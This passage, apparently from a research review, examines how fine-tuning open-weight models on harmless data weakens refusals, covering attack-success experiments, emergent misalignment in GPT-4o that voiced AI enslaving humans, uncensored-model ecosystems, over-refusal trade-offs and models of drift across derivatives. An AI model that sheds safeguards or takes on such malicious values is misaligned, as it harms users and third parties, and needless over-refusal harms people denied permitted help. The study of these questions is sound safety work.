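A third model, Gemma-2-9B, started at 2.1% and ended at 8.5% on average, with a range of 5.8% to 15.4%. All 18 sequences therefore finished less safe than they began. Averaged over the three tasks, the rise was about 5.5 percentage points per fine-tune for Mistral, 9.2 for Llama and 2.1 for Gemma, although in Mistral and Llama most of it came with the first task.

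Individual steps were much less consistent. Orders that begin with the same task share their first step, so the six orders contain 15 separate fine-tunes of each model. Of the 30 fine-tunes of Mistral and Llama, 20 raised the attack success rate, eight lowered it and two left it unchanged. One of the eight, a round of training on code, lowered Mistral's rate by 15 points. Someone who tested only one fine-tune could easily have concluded that harmless training improves safety.

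A dataset's effect also depended on what the model had learned before. Science questions raised Llama's rate by less than 5 points when they came first, but by 13 and 22 points in the two orders in which they came last. Code raised the rate by 25 points when it came first but lowered it by 3 and 14 points when it came last. An estimate based on fine-tunes of official releases may therefore not hold for fine-tunes of derivatives.

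Fine-tuning fairly clearly weakened safety overall in these models. Attack success also rose on three other collections of harmful requests, and repeating one task order with different random seeds changed the final figures by only a few points. The rate rose even when the tasks were not varied. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado split 5,000 code examples into three parts and trained on each in turn, it increased by 17.5 points in Mistral and 22.9 in Llama.

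In an earlier study, *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) found a steeper decline. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and code in turn, and scored it on a composite of three safety tests with a maximum of 100. The score fell from 91.4 to 78.3 after medicine, 61.5 after law and 43.6 after code. Further training on finance and science lowered it to 24.9. The order of the first three subjects made little difference, since all six orders ended between 40.5 and 44.9. Training a version of Mistral on the same three subjects lowered its score from 88.7 to 39.2.

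### Compliance and values

A model that complies with more harmful requests may be complying with more requests of every kind. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado checked this with 500 harmless requests that sound dangerous. Llama refused 72.4% of them before fine-tuning and 12.3% after fine-tuning on three tasks. Mistral's refusal rate fell from 13.0% to 4.0%, and Gemma's fell from 79.0% to 60.6% in the one task order for which they reported it.

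After fine-tuning, Llama's rate of answering harmless requests rose by 60 percentage points, which largely corrected its needless refusals, but its rate of complying with harmful requests also rose by 28 points. Whether that makes it worse overall depends on how much damage a harmful answer does compared with a needless refusal. The trade-off was worse for Mistral, whose rates rose by 9 and 17 points respectively. On these measures, both models became more likely to do what the user asks. That makes them less safe if users ask for dangerous things, but it does not show that they have become more malicious or less honest.

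A low refusal rate does not always mean that a model complies with harmful requests. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned guardrail models on 2,000 harmless examples. Before fine-tuning, one of the models, Granite Guardian, refused 85% of harmful test requests. Afterwards it refused none, but it didn't comply with any because its output had become incoherent. The test used only 20 requests, so the figures for the other guardrail models are also rough.

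There is much less evidence about honesty and other values. The SafeAnchor experiment offers some indirect evidence through its composite score, which averages the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, its truthfulness on questions that invite common misconceptions, and its freedom from social bias. The average fell by 47.8 points, so the sum of the three scores fell by about 143. Refusals can account for at most 100 of those points, so truthfulness and freedom from bias must have lost at least 43 between them. The model's score on a broad test of academic subjects fell only from 46.1 to 44.8, so it had not simply lost its general knowledge.

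This would be good evidence of a wider tilt if the composite were reliable, but its starting score of 91.4 is doubtful. That score requires the model's truthfulness to have been at least 74%, and Meta, which made the model, published a figure of about 57% in 2023. Guo, Wu and Yiu may have scored the test differently, but the inference about honesty is weak until someone repeats the measurement.

The small model that learned to agree with wrong suggestions in Soubki and colleagues' arithmetic experiment lost a kind of honesty, though nobody intended it to. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that they had fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes asserted that AI should enslave humans. A version they trained on secure code showed no such change. Narrow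 training can therefore shift a model's broader values, but in that experiment it did so only when the training data was itself harmful.

The evidence that fine-tuning tends to weaken refusals is therefore far stronger than the evidence that it tends to weaken anything else. This limits the argument about populations of models, because weaker refusals matter mostly when a user wants something harmful, whereas a loss of honesty would affect everyone.

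### The method of training

The fine-tuning method matters as much as the training data. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights. LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Both of the experiments with sequences of tasks used LoRA. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on a standard set of harmless instructions. The table gives the attack success rates.

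| Model | Method | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Full | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Full | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

The alarming figures for full fine-tuning probably exaggerate how strongly fine-tuning tends to weaken safety in models that anyone would use. The same training cut Llama's score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge from 69% to 55% after 100 examples and to 28% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Few people would publish a model in that state, and even fewer would build on it.

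LoRA did much less damage to general knowledge, so its results are a better guide. Training on 100 examples made both models slightly safer, but training on 5,000 raised attack success by 39 points in Llama and by only 2 in Qwen. The effect on safety therefore varies greatly with the amount of training and the original model, even when the data and the method are the same.

Researchers have proposed several largely compatible explanations for why refusals are so fragile. Qi and colleagues suggested in later work that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer, which further training easily changes. Guo, Chen and colleagues argue that a fine-tuned model still recognises a harmful request but that this recognition no longer leads to a refusal. In support, they found that starting the model's answer with an apology cut attack success from 59.6% to 2.1% in one damaged version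 of Llama, with no further training. They also doubt that a few unlucky examples cause the damage, because 100 examples chosen to conflict as little as possible with safety training still raised attack success above 50%. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, found that training Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples moved its weights steadily in the direction that deliberately harmful training would have taken them. The model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 during the early, fast part of this movement, and then dropped below 1. If that pattern is common, a model could pass a safety test after one fine-tune and fail badly after a little more training.

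### Mixing refusals back in

Fine-tuning's tendency to weaken safety is easy to reverse, at least on the usual tests. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated three of their task orders after adding 500 examples to each task, 350 of them harmful requests paired with refusals and 150 of them harmless but suspicious-sounding requests paired with helpful answers. Attack success ended at 1.0% in Mistral and 1.2% in Llama, well below either model's starting rate.

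The drawback was that both models refused more harmless requests. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, Mistral's refusal rate rose from 13.0% to 66.4%. Llama, which already refused most of them, rose from 72.4% to 77.2%. On an easier set of harmless requests, where both models had refused about 5%, the rates rose to 28% and 25%.

They also trained the model to reproduce the original model's predictions on the same 500 examples, instead of the supplied answers. This left attack success at 46.7% in Mistral and 4.9% in Llama, slightly below the starting values, and raised over-refusal by only a few points. The method preserves the original model's behaviour, including its faults. In the Price equation, it brings the transmission term close to zero, whereas training on refusals makes that term strongly negative.

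Combining the two methods gave intermediate results in Mistral, with attack success averaging 7.4% and over-refusal 61.5% across all six orders. In two of the orders, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tried a mixture of examples with equal numbers of refusals and helpful answers. Compared with the original mixture, this lowered Mistral's over-refusal by 11 to 15 percentage points and raised attack success by 1 to 6.

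None of this had much effect on how well the models learned their tasks. Mistral's average score for writing code ended between 53.2 and 54.1 with or without the extra examples. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to protect safety, but it also means a developer who tests only the task won't notice if the model starts refusing too little or too much.

Mixing in safety data worked less well for Guo, Wu and Yiu. When it made up 10% of the training data, their composite score ended at 64.8, better than 43.6 but far below the original 91.4. One possible reason is that the composite also counts truthfulness and bias, which examples of refusals do not teach. Their method estimates which changes to the added weights matter most for safety and steers the training away from them. It also checks the model's refusals after each subject and briefly retrains the model if they have weakened. With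 this method, the score ended at 85.2, and performance in the three subjects was only about a point lower than with ordinary fine-tuning.

Preparing a model in advance seems to help less. Guo, Chen and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B extra safety training until it complied with none of the harmful test requests, then fine-tuned it with LoRA on 5,000 harmless examples. Attack success then rose to 31.2% when the extra safety training had used 10,000 examples, and to 58.8% when it had used 256. The second result is worse than the 44.8% for the model with no extra safety training.

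A few safety examples can repair the damage afterwards. In the same study, ten brought attack success back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 did so after fine-tuning on 5,000. General ability mostly held up, although Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results suggest that over-refusal is the side effect to check for.

Looking inside the model is not a reliable substitute for these tests. In many models, refusal depends largely on one direction in the internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a request, but keeping that direction intact does not guarantee safety. In Mistral, attack success was 46.7% after training on the original model's predictions, which preserved the direction almost perfectly, and 1.0% after training on refusals, which rotated it considerably.

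Fine-tuning tends to weaken safety by default when people train only for a task. If they routinely added a few hundred well-chosen examples, this tendency would disappear, and fine-tuning might even strengthen safety.

### Fine-tunes that people have published

In all of these experiments, researchers chose the data and the settings. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi instead measured models that other people had published on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model weights. For the smaller models, they started with about 2,700 derivatives of four original models, found well-documented ones using keywords and an automated reading of the description pages, and picked a varied set by hand. They then kept two of the four families and added two groups of larger models.

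The table compares each group's average with the original model that its developer had trained to follow instructions. The safety score averages five tests of harmful requests, and a positive change means a safer model.

| Original model | Models compared | Change in safety score | Change in over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | −4.9 points | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | +0.7 points | +20.1 points |
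| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | +1.4 points | +3.8 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | −2.3 points | +3.5 points |

Safety fell in two groups and rose slightly in the other two. Over-refusal rose in three of the four, the opposite of what happened in the laboratory sequences. If these models share a bias, it is not simply towards compliance.

The largest fall in safety is also overstated. One of the eight models in the Llama-3.2-1B group is Meta's version from before instruction training, so it is an ancestor of the comparison model, not a derivative. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points and the median is 2.0. One of the other seven models accounts for about two thirds of that average loss.

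The Qwen3-1.7B average combines large changes in both directions. One of its four models is a guardrail and another was trained on deliberately harmful data, so neither is much evidence about accidental side effects. Of the other two, a coding model lost 13 points of safety, while a model trained to call software functions gained 18 points but also rose 30 points in over-refusal.

Differences of a point or two mean little, because the three models that judged each answer by majority vote all agreed on only 22% of the answers. The clearest change was in general ability, which fell by 8 to 13 points in every group. Fine-tuning these models for one purpose evidently weakens their other abilities more consistently than it weakens their refusals.

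Seth and colleagues mention another audit of published models, in which results differed from test to test even within one model family. Neither audit rules out that fine-tuning shifts safety in one direction on average. Han and Takahashi's sample is small and hand-picked, so its average could be higher or lower than the average for all published derivatives. For example, it over-represents well-documented models, whose makers may also be more careful about safety.

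### How general the tilt is

Most of these experiments used models released before 2026, but the same tilt appears in a newer one. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested VibeThinker-3B, a small model trained to reason at length that does very well at mathematics. A judge rated 15.4% of its responses to harmful requests as unsafe, compared with 10.5% for its base model, Qwen2.5-3B. Latif and colleagues then trained it on 30 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, rewarding both refusals and helpful answers. The unsafe share fell to 9.9%, while accuracy on a mathematics test fell only from 93.0% to 92.5%. This is only one derivative, but it is a real one whose developers were pursuing something other than safety.

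They also followed OLMo 3, a 7-billion-weight model whose developers released a version after each stage of training. On one test, the version before any fine-tuning gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of harmful requests. The first stage of fine-tuning for the ordinary chat version cut this to 3.0%, and after two more stages it was 3.9%. On a second test, the rate fell from 35.4% to 4.8%, then rose to 9.8%. Later training undid part of an earlier gain even within one developer's process.

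Other versions of OLMo 3 suggest that the effect of fine-tuning depends on the starting model. The developers trained five versions directly from the original, with no intermediate fine-tuning, on tasks such as mathematics, code or following instructions. On the first test, four of the five gave fewer unsafe answers than the original, and the fifth gave more, at 55.7%. Training for a task therefore does not push every model towards unsafe answers. The shift towards unsafe answers looks more like a loss of what safety training had added, and a model with little of that to lose may not show it.

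The biggest gap in the evidence concerns model size. Almost all the models in these studies have between 1 and 9 billion weights, and the one larger group is four hand-picked derivatives of a 27-billion-weight model. Guo, Wu and Yiu cite work in which larger models reverted more readily to their behaviour from before safety training, so fine-tuning would tend to weaken their safety more. Nobody in these studies ran the same sequences of harmless tasks on a model as large as those leading developers now release.

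It is well established that fine-tuning small open-weight models on a few thousand harmless examples without precautions usually weakens refusals. The size of this effect is much less certain. With LoRA, the average change per fine-tune ranges from almost nothing in Qwen2.5-7B to tens of points in some versions of Llama. Among published derivatives, even the direction of the change is in doubt. Comparing a random sample of these derivatives with their own parents, and sorting them by whether their makers meant to change their safety, would give better evidence of the actual bias than more laboratory fine-tuning sequences.

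## Whether the changes accumulate and whether users select against them

If each round of fine-tuning weakens refusals a little, a long chain of derivatives could end up far less safe than the model it started from. But this can happen only if people keep building on derivatives and neither users nor developers counteract the decline. Hugging Face records show that most chains are short. New official releases also replace old ones so quickly that a decline has little time to build up in any one lineage. There is less evidence on what users want, and it is more mixed.

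### Family trees on Hugging Face

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the public records of 1.86 million models. They built family trees from the entries on Hugging Face where the maker of a derivative can name its parent. One tree starts with a language model from IBM and contains 146 derivatives. IBM's model has 18 children, but 13 are just compressed copies, and only two of the other five have descendants.

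The deepest trees reach nearly 40 generations, counting merged and repackaged models as well as fine-tunes, but such long chains are rare. Of the 191,072 links in the data between a fine-tuned model and its parent, 40,922 have a parent that was itself a fine-tune, and in 10,965 of those the grandparent was one too. About 79% of fine-tunes are therefore one step from the root of a tree, 16% are two steps away, and fewer than 6% are three or more steps away.

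The 79% is a rough estimate of the restart share, the share of new derivatives made directly from an official release, and it could be too high or too low. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* that naming a parent is optional and nobody checks the entry. A derivative looks like a root if its maker left the entry blank, which makes the estimate too high. But companies often publish a raw model alongside a version trained to follow instructions, and may list the trained version as a fine-tune of the raw one. A derivative of the trained version then appears to be two steps from the root even though it was made directly from an official release, which makes the estimate too low.

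Most fine-tuned models start from a few base models. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) reports that 52 of 4,121 base models account for 80% of all fine-tunes.

There is good evidence that derivatives pass on their changes, so the length of a chain matters. Fine-tuning makes a model assign a higher probability to its training examples, and Ogawa and colleagues found that a child model keeps much of this increase even when its own training covers a different task. They built 25 small family trees and tried to reconstruct them from these traces, knowing only the root and the list of tasks. Their method found the right parent for 74% of the models, whereas guessing would succeed about one time in six. For refusals, the best evidence still comes from Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, who fine-tuned models on sequences of harmless tasks. The average attack success rate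 stayed well above its starting value after the second and third tasks.

### Changes with a direction

Laufer and colleagues also asked whether models change in a consistent direction from parent to child. They used the labels that makers attach to their models, such as the licence, the task and the supported languages, in place of DNA. Two models counted as similar if they shared many labels, with rare labels given more weight. Models from the same family were more alike than models picked at random. But two fine-tunes of the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent.

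If two children each change a few labels at random and independently, they differ from each other by both sets of changes, but each differs from the parent by only one set. They can be closer to each other than to the parent only if they tend to change in the same way, for example if both drop most of the parent's languages and keep English. The finding that they are closer is therefore a sign of directed change.

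Some of the resemblance may come from software, though, because a tool that fills in the same labels for everyone would make siblings look alike. About 30% of derivatives have descriptions that mention automatic generation. The largest families also dominate the comparison, because a parent with 500 children contributes 124,750 pairs of siblings.

The licences show the direction more clearly. In 320,065 derivations, the child had a different licence from its parent 15% of the time. Laufer and colleagues ordered the 20 most common licences so that as many of these changes as possible ran from a licence earlier in the list to a later one. This order fitted 84% of the changes, whereas changes in random directions would fit any given order only about half the time. Licences that companies wrote for their own models, such as Google's Gemma licence, come early in the list, and most of the later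 ones place fewer restrictions on users. Some of the changes may violate the terms of the parent's licence.

Part of this pattern depends on which licences the parents had. Laufer and colleagues counted the changes in each direction without adjusting for how many parents had each licence. If most parents have company licences and people who switch simply pick a popular alternative, most changes will lead away from company licences, just as more letters changed away from G and C in the tuberculosis bacteria partly because there were more Gs and Cs to change. The average derivative still differs from its parent in a consistent direction, which is all a tilt requires, but the 84% does not measure how strongly people prefer one licence to another.

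These trends are not evidence about safety. The labels record how a model is described, and a model whose description no longer mentions Thai may still answer in Thai. The safety argument also concerns unintended side effects, whereas developers choose a licence deliberately. Laufer and colleagues reasonably attribute the trends to market pressure and developers' habits. The study makes it more plausible that many independent developers can push a trait in the same direction, but finding out whether refusals are such a trait would require testing the models themselves.

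### How much use goes to derivatives

Most people who use AI never use a public derivative. Hale (2026) reports in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* that ChatGPT has more than a billion monthly users. Its main models are closed, meaning OpenAI keeps the weights private. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, cite an estimate that closed models account for 80% of all use.

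Official versions also dominate among open models. *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen, 2026) reports that 0.0015% of the models on Hugging Face receive 95% of the downloads. The two official versions of Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, receive over 80% of the downloads in that model's family. If that split held for all open models, derivatives made by other people would account for less than 4% of total AI use.

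Longpre and colleagues hired annotators to trace the origins of 2,875 heavily downloaded models, including image and speech models. Fine-tuning on labelled examples was the most common way of deriving a model, accounting for 21% of downloads, followed by further training on raw data at 16%. Only 7% of downloads went to models that had been through two or more rounds of derivation. These figures include derivatives that companies made from their own models, so the share of outsiders' derivatives is smaller.

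Over 22% of recent downloads came from three organisations that mainly convert existing models into more convenient formats. Their versions count as derivatives but are meant to keep the original model's behaviour.

Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. Automated software inflates the count by downloading some models repeatedly without using them. Downloads can also understate use. Lambert and Brand (2026) note in *The ATOM Report* that a company that downloads a model once and runs it on its own computers adds only one to the count, however many customers it serves. If the company fine-tunes the model first, the result may never appear in any public record. Such private derivatives could have more users than all the public ones combined, and nobody outside the companies can measure their safety.

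### What users choose

Users could counteract a decline by avoiding the less safe models. Nordqvist (2026), in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*, describes a study of US card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which found that paying customers often cancel or change provider. But we can't tell from this whether safety affects their choices.

Among derivatives, even selection for ability is weak. Kahana and colleagues tested more than 2,000 fine-tunes from four families and found rarely downloaded models that clearly outperformed the popular ones. In the Llama-3.1-8B family, one such model raised the score on a mathematics test from 83.2% to 96.0%. Over 90% of these models had no documentation of the relevant strengths, so users could not easily find them. Users who wanted a safe derivative would probably have at least as much trouble, especially since Laufer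 and colleagues found that a derivative's description is on average about half as long as its parent model's.

If derivatives tend to be less safe than the models they come from, people's habit of using official versions may protect safety by keeping most use on the safer models. In the Price equation, this counts as selection for safety, even if nobody intends it.

People say they value safety in AI policy, but someone can want strict rules for everyone without choosing a chatbot for its refusals. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 14,239 people chose between proposals for regulating AI. People were about 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if its objective was safety, and the effect ranged from 1 to 22 points between countries. But users have little personal reason to pay for a safer chatbot, because when a chatbot helps with a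 crime, the victims are mostly other people. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose between hypothetical subscription plans, but the plans differed only in price, privacy and advertising, so it cannot show whether buyers would pay for safety.

There is a little evidence that users favour one kind of honesty. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which people talked to chatbots without knowing which model they were using. If anything, they disliked a version that was more sycophantic, or more inclined to tell them what they wanted to hear. They might still dislike a chatbot much less sycophantic than the usual one, since companies may already have adjusted their models to the level people like.

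Refusals are unpopular with users. In the experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), average satisfaction with occasional refusals was 1.23 when the chatbot gave no explanation and 1.91 when it did. Even people who received explanations were slightly less satisfied overall than people who received no refusals. The user studies summarised in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) also found that people prefer refusals that give reasons and suggest alternatives.

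Users who dislike refusals do not necessarily select against safety, because a model can refuse few harmless requests and still reject harmful ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open models and found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. On one test, Qwen2.5-7B refused 0.8% of harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to 0.16% of toxic ones. One of the DeepSeek models refused even fewer harmless requests, 0.26%, but gave unsafe answers to 30% of the toxic ones. A user who tries only harmless requests would find these two models about equally willing to help and would have no reason to prefer the safer one.

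Some people deliberately look for models without refusals. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 "uncensored" models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, or under 2%. They averaged 15,461 downloads each. A few very popular models probably account for much of that average, but it is still high given that over 90% of all models get 15 downloads a month or fewer. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) used a narrower definition and counted 3,471 original uncensored models published between January 2024 and March 2026. Other people had repackaged each one 2.4 times on average. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications that use such models and classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. The rest could have legitimate uses, and at least one company has commissioned an uncensored model for its commercial service.

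Most users show no sign of choosing models for or against safety, while a small group clearly prefers less safe ones. Firms and governments could have more influence than individuals, because one purchasing rule can cover thousands of users, but there is little public evidence on how often safety decides which model they buy.

### When selection looks like a tilt

Demand for less safe models can look like a side effect of fine-tuning. Suppose an official release complies with 10% of harmful test requests, and people make 100 derivatives of it. Half of them comply with 5% and half with 15%, so fine-tuning has not changed the average. If users download each of the less safe derivatives three times as often as each of the safer ones, the average weighted by downloads rises to 12.5%. A researcher who tested only popular derivatives would find them less safe than the original and might blame fine-tuning,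 although users' choices caused the whole difference.

To separate the two, researchers would have to test all of a model's derivatives, or a random sample of them. The tilt is the difference between the derivatives' simple average and the parent's score. The difference between that simple average and an average weighted by downloads measures the effect of users' choices. Weighting by the number of further derivatives instead would show what developers select when they build on one another's models. Biologists use a similar method when they count mutations before selection acts on them. Kahana and colleagues have already used this design for ability, testing whole families and comparing the results with downloads. Repeating their work with safety tests would be the most direct check on the argument about populations of models.

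Two problems would remain. First, a developer may train ten versions and publish only the one that does best at the task. If that version also tends to be less safe, published derivatives will be less safe than fine-tunes in general. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem when researchers report every run. Second, some makers remove refusals on purpose, and researchers would have to exclude those models.

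If models become less safe because fine-tuning is biased in that direction, developers can remove the bias by adding suitable examples to the training data, and most users will not mind. But if the cause is that some users want less safe models, those users will ignore the repaired versions.

### New releases and repairs

A developer usually begins a new generation by training a fresh model on a large amount of text, then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. The new model's refusals come mainly from this later stage, so any weakening of refusals among derivatives of the previous generation does not directly affect it.

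New releases quickly replace old ones. Lambert and Brand tracked which official models people build new derivatives from. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024, the month after it released Llama 3.1, and later fell to 11%. The share of Alibaba's Qwen models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Use can shift even faster. On OpenRouter, which offers models from many companies, Meta's share of the text processed by the ten most used open models fell from 37% to zero in the year to January 2026. Few lineages therefore stay popular long enough for many rounds of fine-tuning to affect a large number of users.

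If developers restore safety with each release, we might expect it to return to roughly the same level each time. Al Hasan and Biswas found some support for this in open models, where rates of refusals and unsafe answers varied less within a developer's family of models than between families. For example, Llama 2 refused 6.6% of harmless requests in one test and Llama 3.1 refused 8.6%, while unsafe answers stayed below 0.12%. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that each developer's training objectives set the level. But they had only a few generations per family, and the differences between families were not statistically significant.

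Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, found less stability. They gave the same 726 prompts to two releases from each of four developers. Experienced testers wrote the prompts to provoke harmful answers, and half of the prompts used images. Human raters judged the responses. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Developer | Earlier release | Later release |
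|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 19% | GPT-5: 27% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.5: 9% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 19% |
| Mistral | Pixtral 12B: 62% | Pixtral Large: 55% |
| Alibaba | Qwen VL Plus: 39% | Qwen Omni: 34% |

The rate rose for two developers and fell for the other two, and the average barely changed, from 32% to 34%. The sizes of the changes are uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, Ford and colleagues give much lower rates for the earlier OpenAI and Anthropic models, which would make those increases larger, and a rate for the earlier Qwen model that would leave almost no change in that family. The panel of raters also changed between rounds, which could have affected the scores.

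Replacement therefore stops changes from accumulating along a chain of derivatives, but it doesn't guarantee that the next model is safer. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright less often than their predecessors, possibly because developers were responding to complaints about needless refusals. If so, users' preferences affect the population mainly through what a few large companies decide to train, and much less through users' choices among derivatives.

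Developers can also repair existing derivatives. *Safety Direction Adapter* describes a small change to the weights that researchers calculate once from the official model and then add to its derivatives without further training. In derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B, this patch raised the average safety score by about 8.5 points, more than fine-tuning had lowered it. It also improved safety in the Qwen3-1.7B family, but with a sharper trade-off against over-refusal and general ability. However, a developer who never tested for lost refusals has no reason to look for such a patch.

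Repairs and new releases do not remove older models. 10a Labs notes that once others have repackaged an uncensored model, copies remain available even if its maker deletes the original. According to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), methods for making open models resistant to uncensoring are still immature. A new release can improve the models most people use, but someone who wants a model without refusals can keep using an old one.

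## How far a population of models would shift

If fine-tuning makes models slightly less safe on average, the effect on a population of models depends on how often people go back to an official release and how strongly they prefer safer models. The simple calculation below illustrates how these quantities combine. It is not a forecast, because its inputs come from three small models and some incomplete records.

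### The tilt and the restart share

Suppose an official release complies with a share x0 of harmful test requests, and people make derivatives in successive rounds. In each round, a share r of the new derivatives, the restart share, start from the official release. The others start from derivatives made in the previous round, whose average attack success rate is x. Each fine-tune adds the tilt, δ, to its parent's rate. If nobody selects for or against safety, the average in the new round is

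x′ = r·x0 + (1 − r)·x + δ.

The first two terms give the average rate of the parents, and the third is the effect of fine-tuning. The average stops changing when x′ equals x, which happens at

x = x0 + δ/r.

The shift is δ/r because 1/r is the average number of fine-tunes between a derivative and the official release. If half of all derivatives start from the release, the average is two fine-tunes and the population ends up 2δ above the release.

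One set of values for δ comes from Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's three-task experiments, in which the average rise per fine-tune was 2.1 percentage points for Gemma, 5.5 for Mistral and 9.2 for Llama. These models have 7 to 9 billion weights, and Lambert and Brand found that models of this size account for about a third of downloads of the leading open language models. The table gives the eventual shift in percentage points.

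| Restart share | Gemma | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| 79% | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| 50% | 4 | 11 | 18 |
| 25% | 8 | 22 | 37 |

The 79% estimate comes from the Hugging Face family trees of Laufer and colleagues. The formula also assumes that the chance of going back to the release is the same at every step. If so, 4.6% of fine-tunes should have a parent and a grandparent that are both fine-tunes. The actual figure is 5.7%, so real chains are only slightly longer than the formula implies.

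Each round covers a fraction r of the remaining distance. At a restart share of 79%, most of the shift happens in the first round. At 25%, it takes eight rounds to cover nine tenths of the distance, and a new official release may replace the old one before then. If people abandoned Mistral's release after two rounds, its derivatives would have shifted by about 10 points instead of 22. But some families last much longer. Lambert and Brand report that Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma each kept about a tenth of new derivatives over a year in which few new versions appeared.

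### Where the straight-line rule fails

With a restart share of 10%, the formula gives Mistral's derivatives an attack success rate of 107%, which is impossible. The formula assumes that every fine-tune does the same damage, but a model that has already lost some of its refusals has fewer left to lose. In the experiments, Llama's average attack success rate rose by about 17 points after the first task but only 4 after the third.

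The equations for a gene with two versions handle this better. Treat each harmful request as a site with two states, refused and answered. Each fine-tune turns a fraction a of the refusals into answers and a fraction b of the answers back into refusals. Setting a to 20% and b to 35% reproduces Llama's average after each task to within a point. Without restarts, the rate would level off at a / (a + b), or 36%. With restarts it settles at

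x = (a + c·r·x0) / (1 − c·(1 − r)),

where c is 1 − a − b, the fraction of any difference between two parents that remains between their derivatives. The table compares the two rules for Llama, whose official release starts at 5.8%.

| Restart share | Straight-line rule | Two-state rule |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 16.0% | 23.4% |
| 79% | 17.4% | 24.4% |
| 50% | 24.2% | 27.5% |
| 25% | 42.6% | 31.2% |
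| 10% | 97.8% | 34.1% |

The straight-line rule overstates the damage in long chains and understates it in short ones. Dividing the total rise by three underestimates the first step, which is the only one most derivatives take. At a restart share of 79%, the two-state rule gives a shift of 19 points for Llama, compared with 12 under the straight-line rule.

The restart share also matters much less under the two-state rule, where lowering it from 90% to 10% raises the average by only 11 points. Even if everyone started from the official release, the average derivative would be 17 points less safe than the release, because a single fine-tune lowers safety by that much.

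Safety may not always level off so soon. In the SafeAnchor experiment, an older Llama model's safety score fell slightly faster with each of the first three subjects. If that pattern is common, long chains are more dangerous than the two-state rule suggests, and the restart share matters more. The experiment stopped after five subjects, so neither rule is reliable for the rare chains of ten or more fine-tunes.

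### How strongly people would have to prefer safer models

If nobody goes back to the official release, r is zero. Under the straight-line rule, the average then rises by δ in every round, and only selection can stop it. Suppose that the number of derivatives people make from a model is proportional to e^(−kx), where x is its attack success rate as a fraction and k is the strength of selection. Suppose also that the rates follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Multiplying this curve by e^(−kx) gives another bell curve of the same width, with its centre lower by k times the variance. Selection therefore cancels the tilt when

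δ = k·Var(x).

Frank derives the same balance from the Price equation.

Take Mistral's tilt of 5.5 points and a standard deviation of 15 points, which means that about two thirds of models lie within 15 points of the average. The variance is 0.15², or 0.0225, so k has to be about 2.4. Compared with an average model, one that is a standard deviation less safe must then leave

e^(−0.055/0.15) = 0.69

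times as many derivatives, or 31% fewer.

A standard deviation of 15 points is probably too large. At the end of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's six task orders, it was 7.4 points for Mistral and 12.2 for Llama. With these spreads, a model one standard deviation less safe would need to have a little over 50% fewer derivatives to offset the average loss of safety in either case. The seven public derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B in *Safety Direction Adapter* ranged from 6 points safer than the official model to 14 points less safe, with an average loss of 3.1 points and a standard deviation of about 6. To offset that loss, the less safe model would need to have about 40% fewer derivatives, which is between the Mistral and Llama figures and the figure for a 15-point spread.

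These are large penalties for a trait that most users don't seem to consider. If people instead preferred less safe models just as strongly, the average would rise twice as fast as without selection.

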